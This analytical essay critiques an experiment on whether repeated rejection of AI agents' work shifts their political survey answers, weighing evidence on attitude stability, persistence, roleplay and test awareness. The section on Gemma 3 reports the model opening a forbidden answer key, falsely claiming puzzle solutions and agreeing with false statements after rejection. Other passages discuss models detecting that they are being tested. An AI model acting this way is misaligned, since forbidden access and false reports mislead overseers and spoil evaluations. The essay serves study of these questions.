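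This would turn the word list into percentages for each model and condition. Suppose 5% of Gemini's texts supported unions after light work and 10% did after grinding work. With one text from each of 368 agents per condition, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, enough to count as an effect. If the figures were 40% and 41%, Gemini's sentence about bargaining rights would be typical of the model and little evidence that grinding work had an effect.

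Blinding the coders would be difficult, because a text that complains about five rejected drafts reveals which condition the agent was in. The researchers could remove descriptions of the task before coding, or have one group of coders mark those descriptions and another judge only the political passages. Coders should also not know what the study is meant to show.

If each agent wrote one tweet and one opinion piece, there are 7,360 texts, which is a manageable number. Language models could code most of them, with people checking a sample. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models as judges and compared their median ratings with human ratings of 200 responses. The correlation was 0.85, and 95% of the ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. That check covered only responses from open-weight models. On responses from the closed Claude, GPT and Gemini models,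 the judges' ratings correlated less strongly with one another, at 0.44 to 0.62, so the agents' texts would need their own human check. Chalkidis also chose judges from companies that had not built the models under study, which is a sensible precaution when the texts are political.

A reader commenting on Imas's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* asked about ways to study such shifts beyond surveys. One way would be to code the texts the agents have already written and match each one with the same agent's survey answers, which would require no new sessions. If the Gemini agents that called for collective bargaining also rated unions higher than other Gemini agents did, that would suggest a small group responded to the work even though the average stayed flat. If their ratings were no different, a Gemini agent's writing about unions would be a poor predictor of its survey answers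 about them.

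## Whether the survey answers amount to attitudes

An attitude is a disposition that stays much the same across differently worded questions, lasts beyond the moment, and guides action. Someone who favors unions will usually say so however a pollster phrases the question, will still favor them next month, and may join one. The definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness, so a language model could have attitudes in this sense. Hall, Imas and Nguyen don't claim that their agents have feelings or consciousness. People don't meet the definition perfectly either, since their survey answers also depend on wording and they don't always act on what they say.

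Many press reports went straight from the survey to the agents' politics. Written out in full, that argument has six steps:

1. Agents gave lower system legitimacy scores after grinding work than after light work.
2. The kind of work caused the difference.
3. Differently worded questions on the same subject would have shown it too.
4. The difference would have lasted beyond the survey.
5. It would have affected what the agents did.
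6. Therefore the agents' political attitudes shifted.

The experiment provides good evidence that the survey answers differed and of what caused the difference, with the strongest evidence for Sonnet 4.5. It provides much less evidence about whether the difference would appear with other question wordings, how long it would last, or whether it would affect what agents do. The researchers are inconsistent about whether to call the answers attitudes. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* they write of "stated views" and put "preferences" in quotation marks, but they also write that agents "sometimes changed their own attitudes."

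### Would other wordings show the same shift?

Both groups of agents rated the same statements, so wording can't explain the gap between them. But wording can affect whether a survey shows a gap at all. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with the Political Compass questionnaire in English and Spanish. With the official wording, only Mistral Large gave clearly more left-wing answers on economics in Spanish. With paraphrases meant to keep the content the same, three other models did too.

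Grinding work affected the agents' answers to every statement in the legitimacy index, which is some evidence that the answers reflect attitudes. But all the statements used the same agree-or-disagree format, and Hall, Imas and Nguyen report no second version of the questionnaire.

Rewording a question can move models' political answers much further than grinding work did. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Switching the terms moved ten models' answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, or nearly a fifth of the scale's range, compared with 2% to 5% for grinding work. The switch reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models, which are more closely related to the models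 in the work experiment.

Loaded terms carry a political signal, so neutral changes to a prompt should matter less, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that changing the language, the phrasing of the instructions or the order of the answer options moved models' positions on the Political Compass. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on real motions under several paraphrased prompts. Small models sometimes switched sides, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did, and the models' overall leanings persisted under every version.

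A model's general leaning thus seems steadier than its answer to any one question, which is some support for using a legitimacy index that averages several statements. But the reported effect is a small change in that average, and a new set of statements could plausibly enlarge it or make it disappear.

### The conversation before the question

Grinding work is one of many things in a conversation that can change a model's political answers, and some of the others change them far more, including in Sonnet 4.5.

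Sonnet 4.5 normally scores well left of center on the Political Compass. When Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, it scored right of center, as did four of the other five models. On the 500 partisan questions, the share of a model's answers that were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%.

If a model's position on a whole questionnaire flips when the person asking introduces themselves differently, it is hard to say that the model has a political attitude. The model may instead be stable in how it adapts. Timoneda explicitly describes each AI system's political behavior as a policy that covers whom it answers, what it tells them and on which topics. In Timoneda's September 2026 audit, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones,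 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

In the same audit, five of the six systems gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism to every kind of user, even when the user pressed them. All six adapted their answers to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where nothing is at stake. Whether a model's answers pass the stability test therefore depends on the subject. Timoneda didn't ask whether society is fair or needs restructuring, but these questions have no settled answer, so models' views on them are probably closer to those that change with the user.

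The manager's rejections didn't indicate which political answers the manager would prefer, so a better comparison is a study in which models read long texts without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political survey questions before and after giving them up to 80,000 words of a political or historical work. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position 18.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0% and GPT-5 13.5%. The stated views tended to move toward the politics of the text.

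Geng and colleagues then removed the sentences most relevant to each survey topic. The shifts didn't consistently shrink, as they should have if the models had been responding to particular arguments. Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading conservative works, both with the full text and without the 200 most relevant sentences. The test covered only ten topics and two models, but it suggests that the general character of a text can move political answers even when the text barely touches the question. That makes it more plausible that a conversation about a rubric could affect ratings of society. It also makes the effect look less like a change of mind, since the model wasn't weighing reasons.

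*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) adds little evidence on whether models have steady views of their own, because it measures how well they follow a user's views. It tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,400 series of conversations in which the user's opinions sometimes changed. The models had to estimate the user's current opinions. The "drift" score also has an odd definition. It compares the direction in which a model revised its estimate with the direction in which the user's opinions moved, but it applies to conversations in which those opinions should not have moved. At most, the benchmark is indirect evidence that models differ in how they handle long histories. GPT-4o was better at registering changes that followed new evidence, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on resisting drift.

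### How long the shift lasts

The agents took the survey soon after the last rejection, and only the news about pay is known to have come in between. A shift that would have faded after one more message would therefore have looked the same as one that affected the rest of a long conversation. Geng and colleagues also measured shifts immediately and left the question of whether they last to later research.

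*Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, an October 2026 study of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, suggests that questionnaire answers can outlast the tone of a model's replies, at least briefly. Frustration in the model's replies built up turn by turn as its work was rejected, then fell to nearly zero when the researchers ended the conversation with a neutral message. Yet the model still reported raised negative feelings on a standard mood questionnaire. Researchers could test whether political answers persist in the same way by putting an unrelated task between the last rejection and the survey.

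In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested whether the shift could outlast the conversation. Agents in the grinding and light conditions wrote a two- or three-paragraph note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing light work. On average, agents that read notes from grinding work gave more "radicalized" answers. The researchers call this follow-up preliminary and give no effect size in the text. If the sessions were split evenly between the two kinds of note, an observed Cohen's d below about 0.22 would not be distinguishable from zero. The notes almost always described the working conditions and "rarely touch on anything political", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' later remark that agents use such notes to transmit political orientation. The new agents more likely reacted to an account of bad work much as the earlier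 ones had reacted to the work itself. A company whose agents always read such notes might still see a lasting effect, but unlike a person's attitude, it could be ended by deleting the file.

### Words and deeds

Hall expects the agents' opinions to affect their actions. "There's no gap between what these agents say and what they do," he told Lichtenberg, and he said the team would test this later. The February experiment measured only what agents wrote, so it couldn't test this. The agents' work in the sessions was writing summaries, but the researchers don't report whether the agents put less effort into them as the rejections mounted.

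Hall's reasoning has some merit. A person can hold an opinion and fail to act on it out of habit, fatigue or fear of the boss. A language model answers a survey and approves an insurance claim in the same way, by producing text that follows from the text before it. But the prompts differ. In a survey, the model is asked for an opinion about society, whereas with a claim it is given a policy, a set of facts and a role to perform. The same mechanism can therefore produce a radical answer to the survey and an ordinary decision on the claim.

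Research on personality has repeatedly found gaps between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable descriptions of their own traits did not consistently predict their behavior in tasks. Later studies make it less likely that the gap arose because the questionnaires were designed for people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned each questionnaire statement into a matching scenario and found that, across 25 models, the answers poorly predicted the models' choices. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire built around the ways models behave, and the answers still barely tracked how people rated the models' open-ended responses. One explanation it offers is that training teaches models to describe themselves as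 helpful assistants without making their behavior match.

These studies mostly test whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others also act more cautiously. Hall's claim is about change within one model, and a model's self-description could be inaccurate but still change in step with its behavior. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) comes closer to this because its experiments directly alter a model's internal activity. The internal changes that affect what a model reports about its risk-taking were nearly independent of those that affect the risks it takes, so either can be changed with little effect on the other.

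Geng and colleagues have the best evidence on politics, and it is kinder to Hall. Besides asking models for their views, they gave them tasks in which each available action implied a position, in the way that choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. Another model judged which position the action reflected. The table shows how often positions changed after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and after reading about politics:

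| Model | Debate: stated views | Debate: actions | Reading: stated views | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

In every case, the models' actions changed along with their stated views, so a conversation that changes a model's opinions may well change its choices too. But Gemini's actions changed about twice as often as its stated views, while GPT-5's changed less often than its stated views. Even when the percentages were equal, as with Claude after reading, the same positions may not have changed in both. Some of the "actions" were only answers to a question about what the model would do.

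When one model tried to persuade another, stated views changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. If grinding work has a similar pattern, five or six rejections could be enough to change an agent's survey answers but too few to have their full effect on its decisions. The answers would then be an early warning of a problem rather than a measure of it.

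A direct test would give agents a real decision after grinding or light work. Hall, Imas and Nguyen mention several, such as ruling on an insurance claim or shortlisting job applicants. Every agent would get the same file and rules, and researchers would compare the decisions. They could also check whether the agents with the lowest legitimacy scores decided differently from others in the same condition. If grinding work changed the decisions but the scores didn't predict them, the survey would be a poor guide to how the work affects agents' behavior.

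### Rejection and rule-breaking in Gemma 3

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* did measure deeds after unexplained rejection, though not political ones. Its authors use "functional welfare" for welfare-like behavior that varies with how well a model is doing relative to its goals, whether or not the model feels anything. They first checked that rejection changed the model's tone. Each setting had 12 scenarios, each with a matched control conversation that kept the task and the number of turns but left out the source of frustration. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the model's last reply for frustration from 0 to 10:

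| Setting | Rejections | Frustration after rejection | Frustration in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A critic who kept changing the demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |

The ordinary requests most resemble the grinding condition, because the model's answers could be perfectly good. They also produced the largest rise in frustration, which went up in all 12 scenarios.

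The researchers then wrote 72 new scenarios. In each, the model received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies, then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open an answer key it was forbidden to read, agree with a false statement, or quit. They ran every scenario three times. Gemma misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections, a rise of 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 20.0).

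This is the clearest sign so far that bare rejection can change what a model does. It is less certain that a bad mood explains the change. Almost all of the rise came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often after rejection. A model that has just been told seven times that its answer is wrong has more use for the key than one that hasn't. In one conversation, the model wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" before opening the file, which could be desperation or a plain account of why it needed help.

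The researchers used probes to estimate states such as frustration and desperation from a model's internal activity. A reading one standard deviation higher on either probe just before an opportunity to misbehave went with about 31% higher odds of misbehavior, after adjusting for the number of rejections. But when the researchers directly pushed the model's internal activity toward desperation, misbehavior fell slightly, by about as much as it did after a random push of the same size. They consider this weak evidence against a causal role because the pushes were small.

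Rejection changed both what Gemma wrote and how it behaved, but the frustration visible in its replies did not predict misbehavior. The political experiment had only the agents' written output as evidence, and low legitimacy scores might likewise accompany a change in behavior without showing which agents will behave differently.

These results all come from one model, Gemma, which shows far more visible distress after rejection than Claude or GPT does. Repeated rejection did not make Gemma careless in general, since it was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors afterward. The study also doesn't concern politics, and a model that peeks at an answer key hasn't expressed a view about whether the system is legitimate.

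### "It is only playing a role"

Many people object that a language model has no views of its own and merely writes what a character, here a frustrated worker, would say.

Hall, Imas and Nguyen largely agree. They accept that agents are "roleplaying" in a sense and that the answers reflect trained personas rather than independent thought, but argue that the roleplay can still have consequences. If an agent playing a resentful worker rules on a claim or drafts a budget, the people affected won't care whether the resentment is real.

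The definition of an attitude supports them on one point, because it doesn't restrict where a disposition comes from. A persona could therefore qualify if it gave consistent answers, lasted and shaped decisions. An agent that stayed in character for a week of work would have something very like an attitude for that week.

The reply still assumes that the agent stays in character when its task changes, which nobody has tested for these agents. A new assignment brings its own instructions and role, so an agent that has just read a company's claims policy may drop the frustrated worker character as quickly as it adopted it. Törnberg and Schimmel's single sentence about a conservative Republican shows how little it can take to change the answers.

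The survey results fit the persona account unevenly. Someone playing a frustrated worker should become warmer toward unions, which exist to deal with unreasonable managers, and Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro expressed less faith in the system but showed no detectable rise in support for unions, which fits the account less well unless a ceiling effect hid the rise. A sharper test would include nonpolitical questions that unhappy and contented workers answer differently, such as how well they expect to sleep or whether they would recommend their job to a friend. If those answers shifted more than the political ones, the political shifts would be a side effect of the agents playing a mood.

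### Signs of test awareness

Hall, Imas and Nguyen saw "clear evidence" in some of the agents' writing that the agents knew they were in a study. They acknowledge that this may limit how well the results apply to agents doing real work. They don't say how many sessions showed these signs or whether the signs were more common in one condition than another.

Awareness could produce the whole effect if agents tried to give the expected answers. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for features of an experiment that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. An agent could easily guess the hypothesis if it saw a manager reject good work six times and then got a survey about unions and inequality. An agent whose summary the manager accepted quickly would have less reason to think anyone expected it to be bitter.

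Törnberg and Schimmel show that models can guess who is asking a political question and which answer that person wants. They asked six models who was probably asking the political questions, and 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. They also asked which answer the person wanted to hear on 30 partisan questions. With no information about the person, the models picked the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models picked the Democratic answer 19% of the time, and their own answers also moved right.

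Knowing that a study is under way seems to matter less. When the person asking claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within five percentage points of its usual level in every model, possibly because the models had already assumed that a researcher was asking. Either way, a model's guess about what the researcher wants is more likely to bias its answers, and that guess could differ between the grinding and light conditions.

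Test awareness might also have hidden part of the effect, since a model that detects signs of a test may give cautious answers near the middle of the scale, whatever its manager did. A commenter on Imas's copy of the post thought that combining a suspicious setup with a survey would make Marxist answers more likely, but conceded that it could make them less likely.

Dropping the sessions in which agents showed signs of suspecting a test wouldn't settle the matter, because agents can suspect one without writing it down. Six unexplained rejections are also stranger than one prompt acceptance, so this would probably remove more of the grinding sessions and leave groups that are no longer comparable. Researchers could instead borrow Törnberg and Schimmel's method and ask a separate set of agents, after each kind of work, to guess which answers the survey's designers want. If the guesses were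 the same in both conditions, demand characteristics would be a poor explanation for the gap.

### Follow-ups and replications

In May 2026 ThePrint reported that Hall was running follow-up studies under more controlled conditions. "Now, we put them in these windowless Docker prisons," Hall said, referring to software environments that isolate a program from the rest of a computer. This isolation removes clues that the agents might find in files or on the internet, but not those in the conversation itself, where the manager's behavior and the survey would look just as odd as before.

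As of early December 2026, there are no known results from this follow-up and no known independent replication of the original experiment. The only known repetitions are the three runs on Sonnet 4.5. The same team carried them out with the same design, so they can't reveal a problem that all three share, such as a questionnaire that lets the agents guess the hypothesis.

The full questionnaire is unpublished, so anyone who repeats the experiment will have to write most of the survey from scratch. The replication would therefore test whether agents still give lower legitimacy scores after grinding work when the questions are worded differently, which the original study couldn't test.
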